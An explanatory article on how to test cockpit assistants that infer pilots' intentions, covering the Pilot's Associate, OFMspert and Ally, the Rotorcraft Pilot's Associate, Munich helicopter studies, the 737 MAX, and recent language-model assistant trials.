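- A wheel has failed to lock, and the pilot is retracting the gear to lower it again.
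- The gear is beyond help, and the pilot intends to land on the aircraft's belly.

Each link from the action to a plan has a rule attached. A belly landing, for instance, is a suitable explanation only if at most one of the three wheels works after several attempts. Other links mark plans that exclude each other, such as a normal landing and a belly landing. Still others connect each plan to the information it requires, and the software uses these links to choose the displays. If it infers the wrong plan, it can therefore show the pilot the wrong page.

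The rules have to describe what the pilot is doing, which may differ from what the pilot ought to do. Rouse and Hammer give the example of a landing with limited thrust. The rule for recognising it should be based on how much thrust the pilot is using. A rule based on engine damage fails when a pilot with two healthy engines practises the manoeuvre.

Software also has to detect when a plan has ended. The Pilot's Associate could delete an old plan when a new one was incompatible with it. But pilots sometimes drop a plan without starting an incompatible one, and Rouse and Hammer note that the software needed a separate mechanism for that. Without it, the software would keep supplying information for the dropped plan.

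When several plans still fit the operator's actions, designers must choose whether the software should wait or guess. Carberry, writing about software that gives advice, reports that two earlier systems stopped at that point, and argues for inferring one goal by default if it is substantially more likely than the others. In a cockpit, the better choice depends on what the software will do with the inferred goal.

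### One control room, step by step

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran the most informative early tests on satellite controllers. Their program, OFMspert, monitored people operating a realistic simulation of a NASA control centre. The operators allocated computers and communication lines to satellites, checked the incoming data and replaced failed equipment. The group later gave the program its own controls and called this version Ally.

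OFMspert relied on an operator function model, a network that links events in the system to the work an operator should then do. When equipment fails, for example, the model calls for a replacement and lists the tasks involved. The software posts those tasks on an internal "blackboard". When the operator acts, it connects the action to every posted task that the action could support. Mitchell (1989), in *Human-Computer Interaction in Distributed Supervisory Control Tasks*, includes a worked case, shortened here:

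| Event | Tasks the software connects it to |
|---|---|
| Contact begins with two satellites | None yet; the software posts tasks for checking data and hardware |
| Operator opens the main telemetry page | Checking the data from each satellite |
| A recording processor fails | None yet; the software posts four tasks for replacing it |
| Operator opens the main telemetry page again | Checking the data from each satellite, and finding how long the replacement must last |
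| Operator opens the schedule of another recording processor | Finding a free replacement |
| Operator opens the schedule of a communication line | None |

The operator opens the same telemetry page twice. Something fails between the two requests, so the software infers an extra purpose for the second, making three in total. It has no evidence that the operator opened the page for all three. The designers chose to link each action to as many purposes as possible, which gives the operator the benefit of the doubt.

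The last action fits no current task, because no communication line has failed. The operator may have been planning ahead, looking around or making a mistake. In the 1989 account, the software connects an action only to tasks posted at the time. *Operator Function Modeling* (Mitchell, 1990) describes a list of unexplained actions that the program re-examines later, in case new events explain them. This helps a tester reading the log afterwards, but the explanation may come too late for an assistant that has to help the operator immediately.

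### Two tests of OFMspert

In 1988 the group compared OFMspert's explanations with two proxies for the operators' real intentions. Patricia Jones, who had helped build the program, reported the work in a master's thesis.

The first study used 30 hours of logs, from three sessions with each of ten operators. The logs recorded every action, the satellites in contact and the equipment that had failed. An expert in the control task read the logs and wrote down the probable reason for each action. The researchers then checked whether OFMspert had connected the action to the same tasks as the expert had.

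In the second study, two operators explained their actions aloud while they worked, over seven sessions each. If an operator forgot to give a reason, the experimenter sometimes asked "Why?". The experimenter then identified the operators' intentions from the transcripts. The operators stated some directly, but the experimenter had to infer others from how the operator used the information on the page.

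The table gives the average share of actions on which OFMspert agreed with each stand-in, for nine of the 13 kinds of action:

| Operator's action | Agreement with the expert | Agreement with the operators' spoken reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Configure equipment for a satellite | 100% | 100% |
| Replace a failed component | 75.3% | 94.8% |
| Reconfigure after a scheduling failure | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Open the main telemetry page | 96.3% | 70.2% |
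| Open a telemetry page for the end of the data chain | 100% | 76.5% |
| Open a satellite's schedule | 66.7% | 85.7% |
| Open an equipment schedule | 21.8% | 90.3% |
| Open the events page | 17.7% | 53.9% |
| Open the "pending" page | 16.7% | 33.3% |

These figures follow the 1989 report. Mitchell's 1990 report and *OFMspert*, Mitchell's short summary of the project, both swap the headings on the two sets of results. The raw counts support the 1989 version, since OFMspert agreed with one operator on 25 of 31 equipment-schedule requests and with the other on all 31, an average of 90.3%.

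Mitchell concluded that OFMspert compared favourably with both stand-ins. That is mostly fair for commands that change the equipment. But the purpose of a command to configure a satellite's equipment is practically obvious from the command itself, so the perfect score there is weak evidence that OFMspert can infer anything. The purpose of opening a schedule is much more ambiguous, and the two studies' results for equipment schedules differ by almost 70 percentage points.

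#### What the gap could mean

One explanation is that the operators knew their own intentions and the expert guessed badly. The expert worked afterwards from logs, which show the page an operator opened but not why. If that is the whole explanation, OFMspert was good at interpreting these requests and the first study underestimated it.

However, the two studies judged different actions. Mitchell attributes many of the mismatches to planning and browsing, which the operator function model left out. Suppose OFMspert was always right when an operator opened a schedule because of a failure and always wrong when an operator was planning ahead. If the ten operators in the first study mostly planned ahead and the two in the second mostly reacted to failures, the same software could score 22% in one study and 90% in the other, even if both stand-ins were entirely correct.

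Talking may also have changed what the operators did. Having to justify each page they opened might have led them to open fewer out of curiosity, which would have removed the actions that OFMspert couldn't explain. The experimenter also had to interpret some of the transcripts, and knowing the model's task list could have influenced the coding.

The expert was not always the stricter judge, since OFMspert's interpretations matched the expert's more often than they matched the operators' on both kinds of telemetry page in the table and on reconfiguration. Some figures are also based on very little data. The operators' result for the "pending" page comes from nine requests, of which OFMspert matched four of six for one operator and none of three for the other.

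The researchers called a match "significantly good" if it exceeded 50% by more than chance would explain. That is a low standard for software that will act on its conclusions. It also doesn't account for how often people agree with one another. If two experts gave the same explanation for only 70% of actions, software that agreed with one of them 70% of the time would be doing about as well as the test could measure.

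A better study would apply both stand-ins to the same actions. Operators would explain their actions aloud, and two experts would label the logs without hearing the explanations. If the operator and both experts agreed but the software differed, the software would probably be wrong. If the people disagreed with each other, testers could not count the action firmly for or against the software.

#### Other stand-ins for the truth

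More recent work has tried asking operators about their priorities. Schneider (2020) argues in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* that earlier research focused on what operators want to do and neglected how they want it done. For example, two crews may intend to follow a vehicle with a drone, but one may care most about staying hidden and the other about never losing sight of the vehicle.

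Schneider had people operate simulated remotely piloted aircraft and rank a set of such "quality goals" at several points in each trial. Events in the simulation were meant to change their priorities. Schneider treated the rankings as the truth and trained an existing learning algorithm to predict them from the situation. Schneider measured how far each predicted ranking was from the operator's, because nine goals can be ordered in 362,880 ways and requiring an exact match would be too strict. Judged against rule-of-thumb thresholds, the accuracy was acceptable. The method is promising, but this result doesn't establish that an aircraft could safely act on the predictions.

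Schneider says older assistants assume that people pursue their goals by the methods the assistants' designers wrote down. Software that learns from operators avoids this weakness. But if it learns from their rankings, it learns what they say matters, which may differ from how they act. A pilot may put safety first when asked and then cut corners under pressure.

Each stand-in can mislead in its own way:

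| Stand-in | Advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An expert reads the log | Doesn't disturb the operator | The log may not contain the reason |
| The operator speaks while working | Captures the reason at the time | Speaking takes attention and may change behaviour |
| The operator ranks priorities | Gives a direct target for learning | Stated priorities may differ from real ones |
| The tester tells the pilot what to do | The tester knows the intention in advance | The pilot may act it out too clearly |
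| The tester looks at what happened next | Needs no opinion from anyone | The pilot may have changed plans |

For the casualty helicopter, testers could put a power line in the path of a pilot who doesn't expect one. The pilot's sudden turn would have a fairly obvious cause, and no one would have to ask the pilot to act.

### Rare intentions and false alarms

Agreement scores can also look good because most of a flight is uneventful. Suppose the crew is evading a threat in 2% of the moments the software examines. The software detects 90% of those moments, but also reports evasion in 5% of the others. In 10,000 moments, the results would be:

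| | Software reports evasion | Software doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew is evading | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Crew is doing something else | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the software's 670 reports of evasion are correct, or about 27%, even though it gives the correct answer in 94.9% of all moments. A program that never reported evasion would be correct in 98% of moments, but it would be useless because it would miss every evasion.

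The share of correct reports depends heavily on how often the intention occurs. Testers tend to fill simulator sessions with threats because an hour of quiet flying teaches them little. If the crew were evading half the time, about 95% of the software's reports would be correct. A team could see that result in the simulator and then find that nearly three-quarters of the same software's reports are wrong in service. Testers should therefore measure the detection and false-alarm rates separately, then use them to calculate the share of correct reports for a realistic mission.

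The problem is difficult to fix by improving accuracy alone. The developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2% to make 90% of the reports right while still detecting 90% of evasions.

The software can also combine evidence over time. Schneider says that assistants like the Pilot's Associate reason about goals with Bayesian graphs. A related method, the hidden Markov model, treats the operator's intention as a hidden state that can change from moment to moment and makes some actions more likely than others.

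Before any report, the odds that the crew is evading are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A report is 18 times as likely during evasion as at other times (90% divided by 5%), so one report raises the odds to 18 to 49, a probability of 27%, as in the example. A second, independent report would raise them to 324 to 49, or 87%.

Independent reports are hard to get. A steep bank lasts several seconds, so a second report during the same bank mostly repeats the first. A different kind of clue would help much more, such as the pilot releasing decoy flares, which makes sense against a missile but not a power line. But waiting for that clue uses up time the assistant was supposed to save.

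### Which mistake costs more

With this display design, wrongly inferring evasion is a worse mistake than missing it. If the helicopter's software mistakenly concludes that the pilots are evading a threat and covers the obstacle map, the crew may hit the power line they were trying to avoid. If it misses a real evasion, the pilots still have the radar warning and can call up the threat map by hand. They lose a few seconds they can barely spare, but they keep the information they were already using.

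A simple calculation turns that judgement into a requirement. Let *p* be the probability that the crew is evading, *B* the benefit of changing the display when it is, and *H* the harm of changing it when it isn't. The change is worth making if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that *p* must exceed *H*/(*H* + *B*). The values below are only illustrative:

| What the software does | Harm compared with benefit | Probability needed |
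|---|---|---|
| Replaces the obstacle map with the threat map | 20 times as large | 95% |
| Adds the threat map beside the obstacle map | One-fifth as large | 17% |

With the 27% from the example, the software should add the second map but not replace the first. Engineers cannot say how accurate an intent model needs to be until they know how the rest of the software will use its output.

If the planner waits for the software to infer evasion before looking for a new route, however, a missed evasion leaves the helicopter with a route through the radar's view. That would be a worse mistake than a false alarm that only produces an unwanted suggestion.

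An average false-alarm rate can hide the dangerous cases. Suppose the 9,800 other moments include 100 in which the pilot is dodging a wire. If the software wrongly reported evasion in 60 of those 100 and in 430 of the remaining 9,700, the overall rate would still be 5%. This pattern is quite likely, because dodging a wire and evading a radar involve similar movements. Testers need a separate false-alarm rate for each activity that the software could confuse with evasion, especially where confusion could cause a crash.

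### How engineers tested the Pilot's Associate

*Verification and validation testing of the Pilot's Associate* (Geddes, 1991) describes how Lockheed's team tied testing closely to design throughout the project. The team tested individual units and subsystems, and used digital combat simulations and prototypes. It also planned to test the functions with people, test real-time speed, and evaluate operational performance with people at the controls. Miller's *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* says the Army's later Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate also estimated its crew's intent.

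A unit test can show that a rule uses the wrong altitude, but only a pilot can show that the rule is about the wrong thing. Speed must be tested separately because a correct inference can arrive after the pilot has moved on to another task. A live demonstration of the Pilot's Associate ran several times slower than real time, so Rouse and Hammer had to use a recording for their experiment.

#### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

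Rouse and Hammer wanted to find what was missing from the software's knowledge of pilots. Their method starts when a pilot objects to something on a display. The tester finds the information requirement that put it there and asks the pilot about the plan behind it. If the pilot agrees with the plan but doesn't want the information, the link between the plan and the requirement is wrong. If the pilot rejects the plan, the tester works through the graph towards the original action, checking each rule and plan on the way.

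A pilot's silence is poor evidence that the software has read the pilot's intent correctly, so Rouse and Hammer distinguish two kinds of question. If the tester asks "Are you trying to land?", a yes gives only weak support, because a pilot may agree with anything plausible. The support is stronger if the tester proposes something the model rules out, such as a page that would be useless for landing, and the pilot firmly rejects it.

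In the experiment, a retired Air Force pilot with 5,000 flying hours watched a recorded mission in which four fighters escorted eight bombers. The pilot commented on the displays, and the experimenter asked about anything that looked doubtful. They found 22 problems in 37 minutes.

Most of the problems came from things missing from the model. The software could not represent a pilot's need to know where certain friendly aircraft were or to see parts of the route ahead. It held more than 500 information requirements with five to ten settings each, but only one problem was a wrong number, so testing those settings more thoroughly would have found very little.

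The gaps also limited the method. The testers hardly used the tracing procedure because the missing requirements left nothing to trace. They also struggled to think of good questions of the second kind during the session.

The experiment has other weaknesses. It involved one pilot, who already knew the Pilot's Associate well and could not control the recorded aircraft. The person who flew the original mission was not an expert and sometimes chose displays just to show them off. The recording also included advice from the planner, so faults in the planner could mask faults in the intent software, and vice versa. The count of 22 is therefore a poor estimate of how many problems the software had, but the experiment shows that an outsider's objections can quickly expose gaps the designers overlooked.

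### Intentions nobody listed

Testers working from the designers' list of plans can only confirm that the software recognises the plans on that list. Rouse and Hammer see the same problem in designed tests generally, because people seldom plan a test for a situation they are unaware of. They think independent testers reduce the problem but are unlikely to remove it.

The team can test how the software handles an unlisted intention by deleting a listed one. For example, they could remove "avoid a wire" from the helicopter's model, retrain it without the relevant recordings, and then replay flights in which pilots dodged wires. Ideally, the software would report that no listed intention fits. If it confidently reports evasion instead, it will probably make similar mistakes with intentions that the designers forgot to list.

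Many probabilistic models will fail this test unless their designers plan for it, because they divide all the probability among the listed intentions. Suppose a pilot turns sharply to look at smoke that may mark another casualty, and the only intentions in the model are evading, avoiding a wire and turning for home. The turn fits all three badly, so the model gives such a movement a chance of 10 in 1,000 during evasion and 1 in 1,000 during each of the others. If the three were equally likely beforehand, the model now puts evasion at 10/12, or 83%, only because the other two fit even worse.

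Designers can add a fourth option, "something else", that allows for a wide range of movements. If this turn has a 50 in 1,000 chance under that option, and the option starts out as likely as each of the others, its probability becomes 50/62, or 81%, and evasion falls to 16%. The assistant can then leave the displays alone. The option needs careful tuning, because an assistant that chooses it too readily will fail to help when the operator needs it.

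OFMspert could leave an action unexplained, so its developers could at least count the unexplained actions. Mitchell mentions that the software could handle planning and browsing by putting every action that fits nothing else into that category. This would make the software look more complete but hide the unexplained actions that could have led testers to a missing intention.

Testers can also let pilots fly freely, ask them to explain their actions in their own words, and sort the answers only afterwards. If testers start with the model's existing categories, they may miss a new intention by putting it in the nearest one. Rouse and Hammer suggest testing for as long as it reveals new types of problem, and expect some testing to continue throughout the software's life.

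The Good–Turing estimate is a rough way to judge whether new reasons for pilots' actions are running out. Suppose pilots explain 400 actions, and 12 of their reasons come up only once. The estimated chance that the next action has a reason nobody has given before is 12/400, or 3%. This assumes that the next flight resembles those in the sample, so 400 explanations from calm simulator sessions would be a poor basis for estimating how often a crew flying down a valley under fire would act for a new reason.

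## Testing the operator and the software together

An intent model can score well on recorded flights and still do badly in a cockpit, because the pilots in a recording don't react to it. Suppose the casualty helicopter's software wrongly infers that the crew is evading a radar and brings up the threat map. The pilots see the map, treat the radar as a threat and move behind the nearest ridge, which the software counts as further evidence of evasion. In a replay, the recorded pilots carry on down the valley whatever the screen shows, and their next movements would probably correct the mistake.

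The effect can be large. In the earlier example, the false-alarm rate measured on recordings was 5%. In live flight, the rate might still be 5% while the display is normal, but rise to *r* just after a false alarm because of how the pilots react. If *f* is the long-run share of non-evading moments with a false alarm, then *f* = 0.05(1 − *f*) + *rf*, which gives *f* = 0.05/(1.05 − *r*).

| Chance that one false alarm leads straight to another (*r*) | Share of non-evading moments with a false alarm | Average length of a false alarm, in moments |
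|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in the recordings | 5% | 1.05 |
| 40% | 7.7% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 |

All three rows use the same intent model and differ only in how the pilots react. The pilots' reactions can also help, since *r* would fall to zero if the crew always rejected a false alarm at once and the software accepted the correction.

Live use can also make the software look better than it is. If the software wrongly infers that the crew wants to go home and proposes a route, and the crew accepts it, the log will show the inference as correct. Testers therefore need trials in which real operators fly with the software running and the displays responding to it.

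### The 737 MAX

Conventional software needs such trials too. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, neither learned nor inferred operator intent. Boeing had rated its unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, assuming that the crew would recognise the problem, pull back on the control column, retrim the aircraft and, if necessary, follow an existing procedure to cut power to the trim motor.

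The US National Transportation Safety Board examined those assumptions in a 2019 report. Boeing had tested the failure in a simulator by making the tail surface move, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. On the real flights, that sensor also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews of both accident flights, and of an earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely with the same fault, did not all respond as Boeing had assumed. The crashes killed 346 people. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the failure in a simulator, rather than the assumed four, and had judged the result catastrophic.

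Pilots took part in Boeing's tests, but the tests left out most of what a crew would see and hear. Testers can avoid this by introducing a fault at its source and letting every consequence reach the cockpit. For the casualty helicopter, they would feed the radar receiver a false signal, so that the crew would both hear the warning and lose the obstacle map.

### What a joint trial measures

The most important measure is how well the crew performed the task, including whether they collected the casualties, how long they took, how close they came to the ground and how long they were visible to radar. A simulator can record all of this, so the measurements don't depend on anyone's opinion. But results vary widely between crews and missions, so a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

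Workload is the effort a task demands of the operator. Testers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), on which operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Testers can also add a small second task to see how much attention the operator has left for it, or use sensors that track the eyes, heart or brain. Lower workload is usually better, but a crew that has stopped paying attention may also report it.

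The number of overrides is equally ambiguous, because a crew that rarely corrects the software may have a very good assistant or may have stopped checking it. Testers can interpret that number only if they know how often the software was wrong. They also need to compare pilots' trust with the software's reliability, because trust is useful only when the two match. A questionnaire can record how much pilots say they trust an assistant, but testers learn more by checking whether pilots accept its good advice and reject its bad advice.

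A joint trial should also measure how long the crew takes to recover from a wrong inference. Suppose two assistants each put up the wrong display ten times an hour. If the crew can notice and undo each of the first assistant's mistakes in two seconds, they spend 20 seconds of each hour with the wrong display. If each of the second assistant's mistakes takes 40 seconds, they spend nearly seven minutes. The two assistants would have the same accuracy score. Mistakes may be too rare to appear in a short trial, so testers have to cause some deliberately.

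In *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, Miller and Dorneich (2006) review 25 years of associate systems and argue that designers must plan for the moments when the software is wrong. An off switch is a crude remedy. The software can also ask before it changes a display, announce the change, or let the operator return quickly to the previous display. They add that users often change their minds about how they want to work with an associate after even a short session with a real one, which is a good reason not to settle these choices by interview.

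### Ally and the choice of comparison

A test result means little without a suitable comparison. Before the Georgia Tech group that built OFMspert tested an assistant in its simulated satellite control room, it compared two interfaces there. Ten operators called up pages by keyboard, and ten others used icons and windows laid out according to the operator function model. Operators took an average of 312 seconds to detect a stopped data flow with the keyboard and 57 seconds with the icons and windows. Neither group had an assistant that inferred intentions. If the researchers had introduced the new display and an assistant together, they could easily have credited the assistant with the improvement.

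James Bushman's doctoral research, as Mitchell describes it, compared Ally, the version of OFMspert with its own controls, to a human colleague. Some teams paired an operator with Ally, and others paired two human operators. The researchers measured how long each team took to deal with hardware failures, three kinds of software failure and schedule conflicts, and counted correct responses to unscheduled requests for support.

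In Mitchell's charts, operators working with Ally performed in the same broad range as those working with a human colleague. The average time to deal with a hardware failure stayed between 15 and 40 seconds, and teams gave two to three correct responses to support requests per session. Those ranges are wide enough to include a meaningful difference in either direction, but they suggest that operators with Ally did not do drastically worse.

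The comparison is useful to a manager who wants to know whether software could replace the second person in a control room. It is less useful for finding out whether Ally helps, because no operator worked alone. If the task were easy enough for one operator, both kinds of team would do equally well even if neither partner contributed anything.

Another of the group's projects shows why a sensible design still needs a trial. The group built a tutoring program for the same control room and compared its students with people who had spent the same time, about five hours, only practising on the simulator. The tutored students did no better, and on some measures worse. Mitchell suggests this was because the tutor taught one problem at a time, while the others had practised handling several at once, as the job requires.

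### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Army's $80 million Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate programme built an assistant for two-pilot attack and scout helicopters. The assistant could plan routes, assess threats and rearrange the cockpit displays. Miller reports a trial of the display software, held in Boeing's full-mission simulator in February and March 1998.

Eight pilots flew in four crews, after an average of 10.8 hours of simulator training and 13.9 hours in the classroom. Each crew flew 14 part-missions of 20 to 50 minutes and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, using the associate in half of the missions of each type. Crews chose their own tactics in the full missions, and people played the operations centre, the artillery and the wingmen. The order of flying with and without the associate varied between crews, so that practice would not favour either condition.

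The helicopter had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment in both conditions, which was the trial's best feature. *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation* (Heers and Casper, 1998) compared the advanced equipment with a more basic set in the same programme. Its four crews reported lower workload and a better grasp of the situation with the advanced set. If Miller's team had compared the full system with the basic helicopter, some of the benefit would have come from the longer-range sensors.

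#### What the pilots reported

| TLX rating, 0 to 100 | Advanced equipment alone | With the associate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 57 | 46 |
| Physical demand | 54 | 40 |
| Time pressure | 62 | 46 |
| Effort | 63 | 49 |
| Frustration | 53 | 46 (not statistically significant) |
| Own performance | 35 | 42 (not statistically significant) |

Mental demand also fell significantly. Pilots thought they were more effective with the associate, by a little over half a point on a five-point scale, averaged over four kinds of mission task. However, their TLX performance ratings showed no reliable change. Miller suggests that pilots may have judged their performance against what they should have achieved with the equipment they had.

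The software inferred intent for only one task, "actions on contact", which is a crew's response to meeting an unexpected enemy. Pilots rated how often it recognised this task correctly at 4.15, where 4 means "frequently" and 5 means "always". They rated how often it triggered when they meant to carry on past the threat at 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". These ratings are encouraging, but they are not error rates, because one pilot may use "frequently" to mean 80% of the time and another 95%. The earlier example showed how much a few percentage points of false alarms can matter.

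The team had set a target in advance of at least 3.5 for the usefulness of each display behaviour, and three of the four tested met it. Pilots said they corrected the displays somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then", and rated the associate as almost always predictable. All eight pilots could switch off any of the display behaviours, but none did during the full missions.

#### Letting the crew see the inference

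Each pilot had four small lighted buttons at the upper right of the instrument panel that displayed, in words, the software's current assessment of the overall mission context and the main tasks of the pilot, the copilot and the associate itself. If one was wrong, the pilot could press the button and enter the right one. A crew that had decided to slip past a threat could correct the software directly, without having to fly in a way that made their intention obvious.

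Pilots rated the four parts of this display between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, though some complained that they had too little training with it. Miller thinks the display and the associate's predictability may explain why pilots tolerated the associate's mistakes. That is plausible, but every crew had the display, so the trial cannot separate its effect from that of the rest of the associate. Covering the buttons for half the missions could have separated the two.

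The buttons are also useful to testers. Each correction is a pilot's own statement of intent, made at the time and for a practical reason. The absence of a correction is much weaker evidence of intent, because a busy pilot may not have looked.

#### What eight pilots' ratings cannot show

The pilots knew when the associate was on, had just spent two weeks learning to use it, and could not report mistakes they hadn't noticed. The workload difference was statistically significant across the eight pilots, but the two pilots in each crew flew the same mission, so their ratings are not independent. Counting each crew once leaves only four results. If the associate had made no difference, all four crews would still favour it by chance one time in 16.

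The trial was also far too short to provide much evidence about rare errors. The four crews flew a total of 36 missions with the associate. Even if none had included a dangerous misreading, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such misreadings would be about one in every 12 missions. The ratings do support the conclusion that trained pilots found the associate helpful and were willing to use it despite its mistakes, but they could not show that it was safe enough to hide an obstacle map.

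Miller left the objective performance data for a later paper. Boeing engineers presented more of the programme's work in two other papers. Benes and Robertson's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation* covered the simulator, and Robertson's *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System* covered the flights that followed. The accounts that reached a wider audience mostly report how much flying was done. Boeing (1999) reported more than 91 successful sorties in a modified Apache helicopter, and Miller and Dorneich mention over 90 flight tests. Neither account includes a measurement of how much better the crews did. When Miller and Dorneich wrote in 2006 that associates had improved human performance, they cited a 1999 account of the display software by Miller and a colleague. On this evidence, the programme did not settle whether the associate improved results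 as well as ratings, although a programme of its size should have.

### The Munich helicopter studies

Researchers at the military university in Munich have built an associate for helicopter crews who also control several drones. It estimates how busy each pilot is and adjusts how much it helps accordingly. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, by Brand and Schulte, describes it as an additional, artificial crew member.

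Estimating workload from measurements of the pilot's body or brain creates another feedback loop. Miller and Dorneich warn that when assistance lowers an operator's measured workload, the software may classify the operator as able to cope and hand the task back, even though the task is as hard as before. The Munich system instead estimates workload from the pilot's tasks. It infers which tasks the pilot is doing from gaze, speech and control inputs, then adds up the demands that each task makes on seeing, hearing, thinking and acting. It also adds up the demands of upcoming tasks, so it can predict an overload.

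The associate does not intervene while the crew is coping. If the pilot overlooks an urgent task but has capacity to spare, the associate only points it out. If the task would overload the pilot, the associate simplifies it, for example by offering a solution that the pilot can accept with one button. It takes over a task only when the crew cannot do it and the risk is high.

Seven experienced military pilots tested the system in a simulator, in four crews, with one pilot serving in two. They trained for about two days and then flew six missions over three days. The missions averaged 46 minutes, and the researchers included many sudden threats and changes of plan to provoke mistakes that good pilots rarely make in routine flying.

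In one case, a pilot switched the landing lights on by mistake during the after-take-off checklist, over ground where an enemy might see them. The associate detected that the pilot was busy flying low, displayed an explanation of the problem and offered to switch the lights off. The pilot accepted by pressing a button on the control stick. In another case, a commander forgot to send a drone ahead to check the next part of the route. The associate predicted an overload, proposed the missing task and, because time was short, accepted the proposal automatically.

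Most of the pilots found the interventions helpful, and the examples show in detail how each one arose, which average ratings cannot do. But the crews never flew the missions without the associate, so nobody knows how many of the mistakes they would have caught themselves a few seconds later. The commander's case also calls for caution because the associate acted without asking, and the trial provides little evidence of what would have happened if it had misread the plan.

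The trial revealed a problem that recordings could not have shown. Occasionally a pilot and the associate began the same task at the same moment, and the pilot had to stop and work out what had happened. The associate tracked the pilot's actions, but both needed time between selecting an action and starting it. Pilots also rated the associate's predictability lower than its transparency. The researchers propose that the associate announce what it is about to do, which should reduce these duplicated actions but would give a busy crew one more thing to listen to.

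### Rating the pilot's interventions

None of these trials had a standard way to record how serious an override was. Robert Joslin, a former FAA test pilot, proposed one in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). His Pilot Intervention Rating Scale is modeled on the Cooper–Harper scale and uses yes-or-no questions that lead to a numerical rating. It applies when a pilot interrupts or overrides automation, or does something the automation has ignored, to keep the aircraft safe.

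| Level | Situation | What the pilot avoided | Rating with an existing procedure | Rating with an improvised procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal flight can continue | Inconvenience | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Normal procedures no longer work, but nobody is in danger | Minor damage or injury | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | The aircraft or people are in danger | Major damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |

Distinguishing existing procedures from improvised ones helps the team find gaps in its checklists and training, because a situation where pilots repeatedly have to invent a response is one that neither covers. Joslin also wants testers to check whether each intervention was right, since a pilot can override good software and make matters worse.

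The ratings depend on the situation as much as on the software. Suppose the helicopter's associate wrongly covers the obstacle map. The pilot records a 1 for this mistake in open country, where the usual method restores the map, but a 6 in front of a power line, where the pilot has to improvise a climb. A team that tested mostly in open country would collect reassuringly low ratings, so the ratings need to be read alongside the list of situations tested.

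A more serious gap is that this scale misses mistakes nobody notices. If the pilot follows wrong advice, there is no intervention to rate, so the flight looks the same as one in which the software was right.

The evidence for the scale is also indirect so far. Flight-test reports are usually proprietary, so Joslin, in *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, tried the scale on voluntary, unverified reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. These can show whether the categories fit real events, but not whether two test pilots watching the same flight would give it the same rating.

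### Trials with language models

Language models have made cockpit assistants much easier to build. A developer can connect an existing model to the aircraft's manuals and let the pilot ask it questions, without writing a plan-goal graph or a task model. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested such an assistant in 2025 with 23 volunteer pilots and a desktop flight simulator.

Some of the pilots could ask questions of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model with access to the aircraft's manual and other aviation material. The rest had LISA, an alerting program that compared the aircraft's state with past accidents and gave short, unprompted warnings. The pilots did not know which system the researchers had built and which was the comparison. They flew a heavily loaded light aircraft from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, on a very hot day, in two scenarios based on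 real accidents.

| Scenario | Correct action | Succeeded with the chat assistant | Succeeded with LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine loses some power during take-off | Abandon the take-off | 0% | 80% |
| Engine is healthy, but heat and terrain make the climb dangerous | Set up the aircraft correctly and climb to 14,500 feet | 36% | 100% |

In the second scenario, nine of the eleven pilots with the chat assistant didn't use it at all, apparently because it had frustrated them in the first. The other two asked it about the flaps. Its answer was that the aircraft would take off better with the flaps slightly lowered, which is true of many training aircraft, but this aircraft's manual called for them to be fully up in these conditions. The answer confirmed what the pilots already half believed. Both crashed, and Arnold and colleagues consider the advice a contributing cause.

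A newer model would probably answer the flap question correctly more often, but any model's errors could cause harm in the same way. A pilot with doubts asked for a second opinion and received a confident wrong one. A more reliable assistant would give pilots better reason to stop checking its answers.

The results for LISA are striking, but the trial favoured it in two ways. First, LISA drew on accident reports and both scenarios copied real accidents, so its performance in an unfamiliar emergency is unknown. Second, both scenarios were dangerous, so a program that told every pilot to abandon every take-off would have passed the first one perfectly. The researchers needed ordinary flights to measure false alarms, and a group with no assistant to show whether the chat model was worse than no assistant. Nine of the eleven pilots ignored the chat model in the second scenario, which made them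 close to an unplanned group of this kind.

#### Adapting to the brain

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model that guided eight licensed pilots through preflight checks in virtual reality. The model changed the form and amount of its guidance according to each pilot's workload, estimated from brain blood flow measured by a sensor on the forehead. The comparison was more careful in one respect, because it included guidance that changed at random as well as a baseline. This let the researchers separate the benefit of adapting to the pilot from the effect of changing the guidance at all.

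Pilots finished faster with the adaptive version and spent more time at what the sensor classed as the best workload for memory and perception. The faster completion is the more convincing result. The system used the sensor's workload estimate to decide how to adapt, so an improvement in estimated workload partly shows that the adaptation worked as intended. However, a preflight check on the ground involves little of the time pressure that the system is meant to relieve.

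#### From the simulator to the aircraft

Several groups have since tested assistants with professional crews. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a European simulator study that recorded nearly a full set of joint-trial measures: where pilots looked, what they decided, their workload and awareness, and how much they trusted the assistant.

A related European project, DARWIN, flew a digital co-pilot in a four-seat aircraft in May 2025. According to DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*, four test pilots made four flights and acted out emergencies such as drowsiness and incapacitation. Acting makes the test safe and lets the testers know what the software should detect, but the software may recognise a pilot pretending to fall asleep much more easily than one who is really tired and trying to hide it.

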